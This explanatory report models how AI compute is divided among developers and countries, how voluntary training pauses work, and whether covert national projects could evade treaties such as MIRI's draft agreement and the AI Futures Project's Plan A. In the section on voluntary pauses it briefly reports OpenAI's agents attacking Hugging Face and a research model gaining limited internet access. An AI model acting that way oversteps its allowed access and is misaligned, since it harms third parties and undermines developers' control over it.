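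The AI Futures Project used this argument to explain why China, with a fifth of America's compute, stays only three to six months behind in *AI 2027*. It put Google at about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute at the time, OpenAI at 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek at barely 1 per cent. In the scenario, China starts to gather its compute in 2026 and puts 10 per cent of the world total, out of the 15 per cent it holds, into a single project. American compute stays divided among companies, although the leading company's share grows.

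| Country in *AI 2027* | Share of world compute | Concentration | Largest project's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 20–27% | 15–20% |
| China | 15% | 67% | 10% |

A fivefold national advantage therefore shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times between the largest projects. The formula used earlier to check Anthropic's scenarios gives a lead of about 13 months for a fivefold advantage and three to six months for an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times. The shorter lead matches the scenario, but China also steals American models and algorithms in it, so compute alone doesn't explain how close China stays.

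The AI Futures Project assumes that American enforcement stays poor and that China centralises almost everything by 2027, which it considers generous to China. But even if China put all 15 points of its national total into one project, it would only match an American leader at the bottom of the 15 to 20 per cent range.

Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 the Chinese project will have 12 per cent of world compute, OpenAI 20 per cent and Google's advanced AI work 16 per cent. For the Chinese figure, Dean assumes that China will devote 90 per cent of its compute to advanced AI. Dean puts the starting share at 20 per cent in one passage and 40 per cent in another, so it is unclear how large an increase the forecast requires.

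### Who had the compute at the end of 2025

Epoch AI has since estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. The last column below shows each median estimate as a share of 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's rough estimate of the world's working AI compute at the time.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
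| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The world total of 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that companies take three months to install new chips. If they take six, the total falls to about 12 million and every share in the table rises by a third.

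Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, compared with the AI Futures Project's earlier figure of 15 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, used slightly less than half of the company's compute. The rest went to cloud customers and other Google products. A modeller who treated all of Google's compute as belonging to one AI project would make that project more than twice as large as it was.

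Concentration can also change quickly while the national total stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Based on the medians above, the deal would raise Anthropic's compute by a quarter and halve SpaceXAI's.

Epoch AI also gives an illustration in which the leading developers quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. At those rates OpenAI's share would reach about 15 per cent at the end of 2026 and 19 per cent a year later, close to what *AI 2027* assumed for the leading American developer.

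Epoch AI has not yet published similar estimates for Chinese developers. Its other figures imply that China had acquired about 1.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including smuggled chips but not rented ones. If China had put two-thirds of these into one project, as in *AI 2027*, the project would have had about 1.3 million. Anthropic had slightly fewer than that, and OpenAI had 1.4 times as many.

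### One rental rule, several Chinese developers

Press reports from late 2026 describe Chinese companies still seeking compute separately, with no sign of a national project. The November 2026 American rule on rented compute therefore shows what a model misses when it treats China as one actor.

| Developer | Where its compute comes from | Reported or expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Overseas data centres, a stockpile of Nvidia chips, its own chips | Its shortage could worsen over two years |
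| Tencent | A stockpile of Nvidia chips, more Chinese chips from 2027 | Slower training and later updates |
| Moonshot | Mostly rented, preferably overseas | Time between major releases could double |
| Zhipu | Nvidia and Huawei chips | Flagship model late, perhaps until 2027 |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia chips, increasingly Huawei's | Reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips |

According to an article in the Hindustan Times, large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have two advantages over start-ups. They are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones, and their other businesses can support them through a slow year. The start-ups Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors, so a long delay could put them out of business.

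Size is only a rough guide to how much a company depends on rented chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, names Alibaba and Moonshot as heavy users of overseas data centres in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu and DeepSeek are much smaller than Alibaba but have worked with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips. An education technology founder says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that companies that only build applications on existing models have felt little effect.

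Zhipu's delay is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because the rule would explain only part of it. The company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and the rule took effect only on the 19th. An anonymous source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes the delay partly to American developers' better safeguards against distillation. The source says Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the rule could cause a further delay, pushing the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

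Moonshot is more exposed to a loss of overseas compute. It has put out a major release about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, and that K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. The source also said Chinese data centres couldn't make up the loss. However, this estimate comes from one anonymous source, and Moonshot is trying to rent more compute in Europe.

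The earlier formula for compute delay shows that individual companies' delays can differ widely from the national average. Suppose the rule stops 57 per cent of rented compute, as in the earlier example, and compute would otherwise grow 1.5-fold a year. A company that rents 10 per cent of its compute falls less than two months behind, and one that rents 80 per cent falls 18 months behind. For the country as a whole, with a third of compute rented, the delay is about six months. These are delays in compute, and the delays to models could be shorter.

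The rule could even increase the concentration of compute in China. Suppose China has 100 units of compute, 15 of them held by its largest project. The rule removes 20 units, mostly from start-ups, and some of those start-ups close. If the largest project takes over enough of their Chinese chips to reach 16 units, its share rises from 15 to 20 per cent. China would then have less compute overall but a slightly larger leading project. A model with a single Chinese actor can't represent this possibility.

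### Voluntary pauses in 2026

Developers under the same law can also differ in the limits they set for themselves. Anthropic's original safety policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026.

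The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says it can't commit to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

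People disagree about how large a change this was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. A commenter in a discussion of that piece replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that making it depend on others was a massive change. A modeller who read the old promise literally in 2025 would have assumed a unilateral pause, while one who gave weight to the right of revision would have thought a pause less likely.

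The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that one of its AI models had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration could trigger a costly pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the justifications for the change. A forecasting model that assumes developers always report such a level promptly would therefore predict too many pauses.

OpenAI paused some of its work because of its own security failures. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. According to the announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale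 training continued.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Together, the two pauses lasted less than a month. Setting OpenAI's compute to zero during them would understate its use, since some of its chips were still running smaller jobs.

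### A separate rule for each developer

These differences suggest a simple way to model restraint. Each developer gets an amount of compute, a trigger for pausing and a rule for resuming. One might pause after an incident of its own and resume after repairs. Another might pause only if its rivals do, and a third might never pause voluntarily. For the second developer:

chance of pausing = chance that all relevant rivals pause × chance that it can confirm this

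Suppose a developer has two relevant rivals, one with a 60 per cent chance of pausing and the other with a 50 per cent chance, and an 80 per cent chance of being able to confirm their pauses. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that both pause and the developer can confirm it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. If they react to the same events, so that the second never pauses without the first, the chance rises to 40 per cent. Adding a third rival to the independent case, also with a 50 per cent chance of pausing, would cut the chance from 24 per cent to 12. The modeller's choice of which rivals count as relevant therefore matters as much as any of the probabilities.

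If two developers each wait for the other to pause, their rules allow either both to pause or neither. The modeller then has to specify who moves first or what evidence each would accept. Formal models of racing address this problem.

The next step is to find the largest project still running. The table does this with Epoch AI's medians for the five American developers.

| Developers that pause | Largest remaining project (H100-equivalents) | Reduction from OpenAI's level |
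|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.58 million | 9% |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 1.19 million | 32% |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | 1.00 million | 43% |
| All except SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 65% |

If one leading developer pauses, the size of the largest active project changes little, because another developer of similar size continues. Even if four of the five pause, the remaining developer has about a third of OpenAI's compute. If it quadrupled its compute each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, it would reach OpenAI's December 2025 level in about nine months. The result would change if a Chinese developer had more compute than the remaining American one.

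### When separate developers add information

Modelling a bloc's developers separately helps when they differ in ways that a modeller can observe and that affect the answer. Moonshot's reliance on rented chips meets both conditions, at least roughly. Published safety policies also help because companies use them to state when they intend to act, but a model should allow for changes to these policies, since Anthropic has revised its own.

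The ranking of developers is less certain. The interval for DeepMind's compute runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents and contains all of OpenAI's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly log-normal, the chance that OpenAI had more compute is only about 60 per cent. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that some of the inputs are guesswork. Modellers who specify which developer leads should therefore also run the model with the order reversed.

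Forecasts for small companies depend even more on judgement. FutureSearch (2026) gives a median forecast of 0.12 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028 for Reflection AI, an American start-up. It also gives about a 25 per cent chance that a larger company will absorb the start-up's staff, which pulls the low end of the forecast close to zero. A forecaster who only needs the American total can largely ignore this possibility.

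Modelling each developer's decision to pause adds guesses faster than modelling other differences between developers. If five developers can each pause or continue, there are 32 possible combinations, and a full model of how their decisions depend on one another needs 31 separate probabilities. Two training pauses at one company are too little data to estimate them. A modeller could instead assume one common cause, such as a serious incident or a new law, and estimate how strongly each developer would respond to it.

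Modellers can sometimes avoid guessing how chips are divided among developers by calculating which division would change the answer. Suppose a government wants to know whether any Chinese project has more than 500,000 H100-equivalents. With 1.9 million in China, the answer is yes if one project controls more than about 26 per cent of them. Analysts can then look for evidence of a project that large, without estimating every company's share.

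## Countries outside an agreement and secret violations

How other governments can respond to a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents depends on whether its government stayed outside an agreement to limit AI or signed it and is hiding the project. A non-party can openly train above the agreement's cap because it never promised to comply. Other governments know roughly what it is doing, and they have to keep chips from reaching it or make the work too costly to continue. If a party is hiding the project, the other parties have to discover it before they can act. A ban on chip sales to non-parties would not stop the project, because a party can still buy chips lawfully.

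A model of a non-party has to include how far other governments will go to stop it, and a model of a secret project has to include the chance each year that someone finds it. The two cases can also overlap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that a party could secretly move its research to a non-party, where there are no inspections.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would run verification. If it thought waiting was dangerous, it could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, unless the Council objected.

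Governments would look for existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reports, intelligence and inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Members would move large groups of chips into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips would later reduce the number of inspections. The United States and China could also each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust the other's claims.

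Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly all other states. MIRI describes what the coalition would do about the rest. These measures work differently against a country outside the agreement than against a covert project.

| Measure | Against a non-party | Against a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips and chipmaking equipment | Limits how far it can grow | Little effect, since members can buy chips |
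| Registering chips and inspecting their use | Stops it from renting the coalition's chips | The main way to discover it |
| Banning imports of AI services | Cuts its revenue | None while it stays hidden |
| Prohibiting help with banned research anywhere | Makes researchers harder to recruit | Gives staff a legal reason to refuse or report |
| Sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware | Possible as soon as it moves towards superintelligence | Possible only after discovery |

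A member that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters and would face the same escalating measures if it later pursued superintelligence.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can treat a country that pursues a dangerous technology. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered severe sanctions, and other states have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's programme. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and if one superintelligence could cause the extinction that MIRI fears, matching the nuclear treaty's record would not be enough. A modeller who relies on the nuclear comparison should assume a fairly high chance that sanctions fail, and then consider whether the coalition would actually attack.

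### A country that keeps training

Under a cap, the coalition's advantage in compute doesn't keep its models ahead, because its members have agreed not to use that compute for larger training runs. A non-party with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in three days and reach 10^26 FLOP in nine and a half months. The coalition's advantage helps only if members use it to deny the non-party more chips.

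The non-party would take longer to surpass models that other countries trained before the halt. If the largest of these took, for illustration, 10^27 FLOP, the 10,000 chips would need about eight years to match it with the same algorithms. MIRI worries that algorithms would improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the non-party could wait two years for better methods, train for 11 months, and match the old model in just under three years. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would need a little over five years at best.

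MIRI accepts that progress outside the agreement could eventually cancel the coalition's compute advantage, but expects this to take a country with few chips "many years". It is debatable whether three years counts as many, and the estimate depends on who does the research. The agreement would stop most of the world's work on more efficient training. A non-party with 10,000 chips could run far fewer experiments than today's leading companies, and would lose capacity every year if it couldn't replace chips as they wore out. But MIRI notes that few people can advance the most capable models, so a country that recruited even a handful of them could gain a great deal.

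Companies outside the agreement could also outcompete those inside. They would have no inspections to pay for, and they could sell more capable models if their governments allowed them to train above the cap. MIRI worries that companies in member states would then lobby their governments to stay out. It proposes import bans, which would protect these companies in the coalition's own markets but not in countries that had not joined.

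A shortage of chips also limits undercutting, because a company needs compute both to train models and to serve customers. Ten thousand H100s could run a capable model for a small number of users, but not for a worldwide business. The danger is greater if a country with many chips stays outside the agreement. In the Institute for Progress's study of Blackwell sales, a quarter of American output went to partner countries when none went to China. An agreement that bound only the United States and China would not cover that compute, which is why MIRI considers it vital to include every country that already has a very large number of advanced chips.

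### Plan A and the chips that nobody finds

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, reported by Axios' *First look* (2026) on 9 July 2026, deals with secret violations in more detail. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training. Most of the world joins by the end of that year. Research resumes in 2030 under rules that make nearly all of it public. Developers then build steadily more capable models until 2035, when they pause again at the level of the best human experts. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of the scenario's six authors put the chance of anything like this happening at 3 to 15 per cent.

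Countries outside the agreement play a small part in Plan A. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces. He adds that their agreement isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI alone. This assumption is stronger than MIRI's and depends on China and the United States keeping control of the chip supply.

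One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The world has about 200 million at that point, and half are used for AI research and development. The project therefore has about 0.25% of all compute, or 0.5% of the compute used for research and development. This amount is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had already moved more than that into China by the end of 2025.

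Several other figures for hidden chips seem at first to disagree. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda quotes the range in the scenario's covert-project supplement. The table converts each figure into a number of hidden chips, using a total of 200 million chips.

| Share of world compute | What it describes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | The hidden project in the scenario's branch | 500,000 |
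| 0.1–1.4% (80% interval) | What China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| About 0.75% | The median of that estimate | 1.5 million |
| Up to about 1% | The most that either side could be hiding after the first year | 2 million |
| 1.5% | The chips that Alexander says inspectors could not track | 3 million |

Alexander's statement that inspectors could track 98.5 per cent of existing chips is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's range. The scenario's branch assumes only 500,000 chips, a third of the median, possibly because the median makes no allowance for later detection. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. This figure describes where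 the chips are now, which a government that intended to cheat could change.

The total also changes during the year. Hamamoto reports that the scenario equates 0.001 per cent of world compute with about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of 280 million. One per cent would then be 2.8 million chips rather than two million.

A more serious confusion is over whether the percentage is a share of China's chips or the world's. The supplement's range is a share of the world's compute, but Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under inspection. If China had 8 per cent of the world total, as Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 suggest, and hid 1.5 per cent of the world total, it would be hiding almost a fifth of its own chips. Even the branch's 500,000 would be about 3 per cent of China's stock. A modeller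 who applied the 1.5 per cent to China alone would get 240,000 hidden chips instead of three million.

### How long the hidden project needs

A covert project with a fixed number of chips can still improve if its algorithms do. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the time it needs to match a competitor with more compute is:

years to catch up = ln(compute gap) / ln(g)

In the scenario's branch, 100 million H100-equivalents are used for research legally and 500,000 are used in secret, a 200-fold gap. If efficiency triples each year, the hidden chips can do the work of 200 times as many after 4.8 years. If it grows sixfold each year, this takes 3.0 years.

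| Hidden project and what it is compared with | Gap | Years at 3x | Years at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips, with all legal research compute | 200x | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 million chips, with all legal research compute | 67x | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 2.8 million chips, with all legal research compute | 36x | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| A project with one-thirtieth of a leading developer's compute before the deal | 30x | 3.1 | 1.9 |

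The number of hidden chips matters less than one might expect, because tripling it saves only a year if efficiency triples annually. The last row uses the scenario team's own comparison, which may be the most useful because no single developer has all the legal research compute.

These are the times at which the hidden project could match what legal projects could do with their 2029 chips and algorithms. By then the legal projects would have moved past that level, because they keep growing in Plan A. World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, 300 times the 2029 figure, which means it roughly triples each year. If the hidden project's efficiency also tripled each year, it would not gain on the legal projects, even if their algorithms did not improve. If its efficiency grew sixfold each year and theirs stayed the same, it would need about eight years to catch up. This is one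 reason the AI Futures Project prefers to raise capability by adding chips, which stay where inspectors can see them, rather than by improving algorithms, which can spread to a hidden project.

MIRI's agreement would freeze the frontier of legal AI development, so a covert project of any size would get closer to that frontier every year that its algorithms improve.

Both simplifications in the formula favour the hidden project. The formula assumes that the project's hardware never fails. If a fifth of its chips failed each year and it could not replace them, threefold efficiency growth would increase its effective compute only 2.4-fold a year, and closing a 200-fold gap would take about 6 years. The formula also assumes that every improvement anywhere reaches the project and works on its small stock of chips. If it got only half of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, its efficiency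 would grow 1.7-fold a year and it would need 9.6 years. With both corrections, closing the gap would take about 16 years.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an AI that gave its government a decisive advantage. The group's public estimates allow a rough check. It estimates that ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research, six times slower (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8). If the same relationship holds for larger gaps, 30 times less compute would make it about 14 times slower, with a range of 6 to 22. The scenario team's Eli Lifland expects the explosion to take about a year in an all-out race, starting when AI can fully automate coding. A hidden project with 30 times less compute would then take around 14 years from the same starting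 point.

This is much longer than the three years in the table for the same 30-fold gap, because here the hidden project must make its own discoveries with few chips, whereas in the catch-up formula they come from outside. The most important question is therefore how much the hidden project can learn from others. All the inputs to the 14-year figure come from the same team, so its agreement with Alexander's figure of a decade does not confirm either number. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

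How long the hidden project needs also depends on when the deal starts. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding. If governments waited until AI was doing most AI research, the hidden project would start with far better tools and might need much less time.

A project could also steal a finished model instead of training one. Its catch-up time to that model's level would then be close to zero, but it would still need chips to run many copies and do further research. The AI Futures Project lists how to prevent such theft, and how to prevent distillation, among its open questions. In the scenario, training stays paused until January 2030, when the parties become confident in their defences. The pause would have lasted longer without that confidence.

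### The chance of staying hidden

Slowing the hidden project gives inspectors more time to find it. If they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, independent of earlier years, the project has a 34 per cent chance of staying hidden for 4.8 years and a 4 per cent chance of staying hidden for 14. Supply restrictions and detection therefore reinforce each other in a model, because a project with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives inspectors more chances to discover it.

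The 20 per cent is illustrative, and nobody has the data to estimate the true figure. The annual chances may also depend on one another, since a project that survives the first two years is probably better hidden than average. A modeller can represent this with two types of project, one easy to find and one hard. If half have a 35 per cent annual chance of discovery and half have 5 per cent, the average in the first year is still 20 per cent, but the chance of surviving 14 years rises from 4 to 24 per cent.

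In the modelling behind Plan A, a covert project has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The team expects detection to improve during the 2030s through reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. Neither technology exists in the form the scenario needs. The team thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of 500,000 chips even without them, though it is less confident in that case. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost under $10 billion, with 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the cost of each new data centre, so money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

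### A far more efficient algorithm

Steady efficiency growth may be the wrong assumption. One reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that researchers would probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limiting large data centres would then not be enough to prevent superhuman AI.

If a discovery suddenly makes training J times more efficient, the remaining gap in the formula becomes 200 divided by J. At threefold annual growth, a tenfold improvement reduces the catch-up time from 4.8 years to 2.7, and a hundredfold improvement to about seven months. A 200-fold improvement closes the gap at once. The objection is therefore correct if the improvement is large enough, and the dispute is about how likely that is.

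There is little evidence to settle whether a small secret project could make large algorithmic advances. Defenders of the plan say that large jumps that need little compute have been rare, and that researchers have tried to imitate the brain's design for decades without finding such a jump. Another participant in the discussion thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale experiments, which a small project can't run, but offered no source. The AI Futures Project itself treats the effect of limiting large experiments as an open question.

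The reader proposed restricting the publication of AI research, whereas Plan A requires publication so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. Restricting publication would make it harder for a country outside the agreement or a small group to learn about a breakthrough. It would do less to prevent a secret American or Chinese project, because the reader's proposal would place officials from each country in the other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would know the algorithm, and either could run it without telling the other. The best publication policy therefore depends on whether a modeller thinks countries outside the agreement or its two leading members pose the greater danger.

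Tom Davidson raises a related problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. The banned methods accumulate, and a defector could adopt all of them almost immediately. If these methods would have tripled efficiency each year, five years' worth would improve it 243-fold, enough to close the 200-fold gap. If the rules slowed research so that the yearly gain was only 1.5-fold, five years' worth would improve it less than eightfold. Plan A does try to slow such research, so its protection against covert projects depends on how well that works.

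Davidson is also concerned about hidden compute. Missing 1 per cent of chips may be tolerable in 2029 but would be disastrous in 2034, when 1 per cent of the 60 billion H100-equivalents would be 600 million, three times the world's stock at the start of the deal. To keep hidden compute at 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2034, governments would need to account for all but about one chip in 120,000.

Some participants would rather limit compute and let algorithms improve. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limiting compute leaves less legal hardware for a defector to seize, but it makes hidden hardware more important. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would be insignificant in Plan A's world, but it might be the largest anywhere if other countries had dismantled theirs. To turn such a stock into a military advantage, a government would still have to build robots or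 weapons, which would be conspicuous in a world without much advanced computing.

A breakthrough is better modelled as a separate event than as a higher growth rate. If a discovery that brings a 200-fold gain has a 1 per cent chance each year, it has about a 10 per cent chance of happening within a decade. At 5 per cent a year, the chance over a decade is about 40 per cent. If no breakthrough happens, the ordinary catch-up time still applies, so averaging the two outcomes would give a delay that fits neither.

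### Violations without national approval

All these calculations treat the cheating government as one actor that decides to start a project and then directs it. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar assumption about enforcement. It would ban the most powerful models for 20 years and rely on politically independent national regulators to license developers and shut down prohibited work. A red-team exercise, a search for ways the plan could fail, examined how this would work in China.

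Chinese regulators work within a system led by the Communist Party and can't easily defy the party. The red-team argues that they could come under pressure from the central government, local officials and companies, and might tolerate small violations that grow over time. China currently tends to enforce AI rules in campaigns, strictly on some matters and laxly on others.

Local governments have their own interests, since their leaders gain promotion by attracting investment and increasing growth. An AI company can bring a poorer province money and prestige. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, for example, has strong backing in Anhui. The red-team's closest precedent is the air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and delaying enforcement. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors,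 who bypassed local officials. Laboratories could also break the rules without telling local or central government.

Local Chinese officials have disobeyed national policy on polluting factories, but those factories were numerous and already operating. A large AI cluster is rarer and more valuable, so Beijing might watch it more closely from the start. China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging comparison, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects it alongside Chinese bodies that sit within government ministries. This suggests that outside verification can work without fully independent regulators. The red-team warns against treating China as the only problem, and notes that the United States and its leading developers may currently be the larger obstacle to an agreement.

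A violation becomes more likely as the number of potential violators grows. Suppose a national government has a 5 per cent chance of starting a covert project, and ten local governments or laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of starting one without approval. If these decisions are independent, the chance of at least one project is 22 per cent, more than four times the chance for the national government alone. The percentages are illustrative, and the decisions may not be independent, because a national crackdown would lower all ten local chances together.

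Most of these extra projects would be small. A laboratory with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents would have one ten-thousandth of the legal research compute in Plan A's branch. If efficiency tripled each year, the laboratory would need 8.4 years to close the gap, compared with 4.8 for the national project. A model that counts violations but not their size would exaggerate the danger from local cheating, while a model with one actor per country would omit it.

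The response to discovering a secret project should also depend on who approved it. A national government that knew nothing about the project can help inspectors shut it down, whereas one that ordered it will obstruct them. The other parties may not know at first whether the government was involved. If they mistake a local violation for national cheating, they could abandon an agreement that the central government was trying to keep. If they wrongly accept a claim of ignorance, they give a national project more time. A modeller can include both errors by assigning a probability that the government approved the project and updating it based on whether the government lets inspectors in.

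## Why an actor joins, stays or leaves

If a modeller gives a government a fixed 5 per cent chance of starting a covert project, that chance stays the same even if inspections improve or a rival pulls ahead. The modeller can instead work out what the government would gain or lose by cheating, so that its behaviour changes with its circumstances. This takes more assumptions, but it can show which changes to an agreement would keep a doubtful member from leaving.

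Modellers who try to explain why an actor joins, stays in or leaves an agreement usually rely on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They give every outcome a number, called a payoff, for how much each actor values it. An agreement is stable if no member can get a higher payoff by breaking it while the others comply.

Much of the debate about AI races is over which game best describes the choices governments face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement not to race won't hold unless it changes the payoffs, for example with penalties. In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence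 as a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

### The hardware-guarantee game

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what the chip does. This processor could prove to a foreign government that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit without revealing the exact total, and it could block prohibited work. The third part of the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), examines whether two rival blocs would keep to an agreement that relied on such chips.

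In their game, each bloc gets a payoff of 1 while both comply. If one defects, the other finds out and abandons the agreement too, and they race. The race may end in a catastrophe, which gives both blocs 0. Otherwise one bloc wins and the loser gets 0. If v is the value of winning, d the chance of catastrophe and p the first defector's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, then:

payoff from defecting = v × (1 − d) × p

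The agreement is stable if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie write in their summary that it could hold if a defector's chance of winning is at most 75 per cent, the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent, and winning is worth at least 1.5 times as much as the agreement. The last condition should be "at most 1.5 times", as in their appendix, because a bloc that values winning more gains more by defecting.

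At exactly these values, the payoff from defecting is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 1.01, so defecting is slightly better than complying. According to the appendix, the agreement is stable only if the defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent, which is rounded up to 75 in the summary. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value (payoff) | Higher value (payoff) | Break-even |
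|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of winning | 1.5 | 1.2 (0.81) | 2 (1.35) | 1.48 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 5% (1.07) | 30% (0.79) | 11% |
| Defector's chance of winning | 75% | 60% (0.81) | 90% (1.22) | 74% |

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is quite sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the risk of catastrophe has to be about a third to make up for it. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put winning at 2 to 10, and one that only wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. Aarne and Petrie based the 10 per cent risk on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. They raised that figure to allow for an uncoordinated race. But a government acts on what its own leaders believe, and leaders who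 put the risk at 1 per cent would defect if they had a 68 per cent chance of winning.

The defector's chance of winning depends on how quickly the other bloc notices. In a simple example, the defector has a 50 per cent chance of winning if the other bloc notices at once and a 90 per cent chance if it notices late. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable when the chance of noticing at once is above about 40 per cent.

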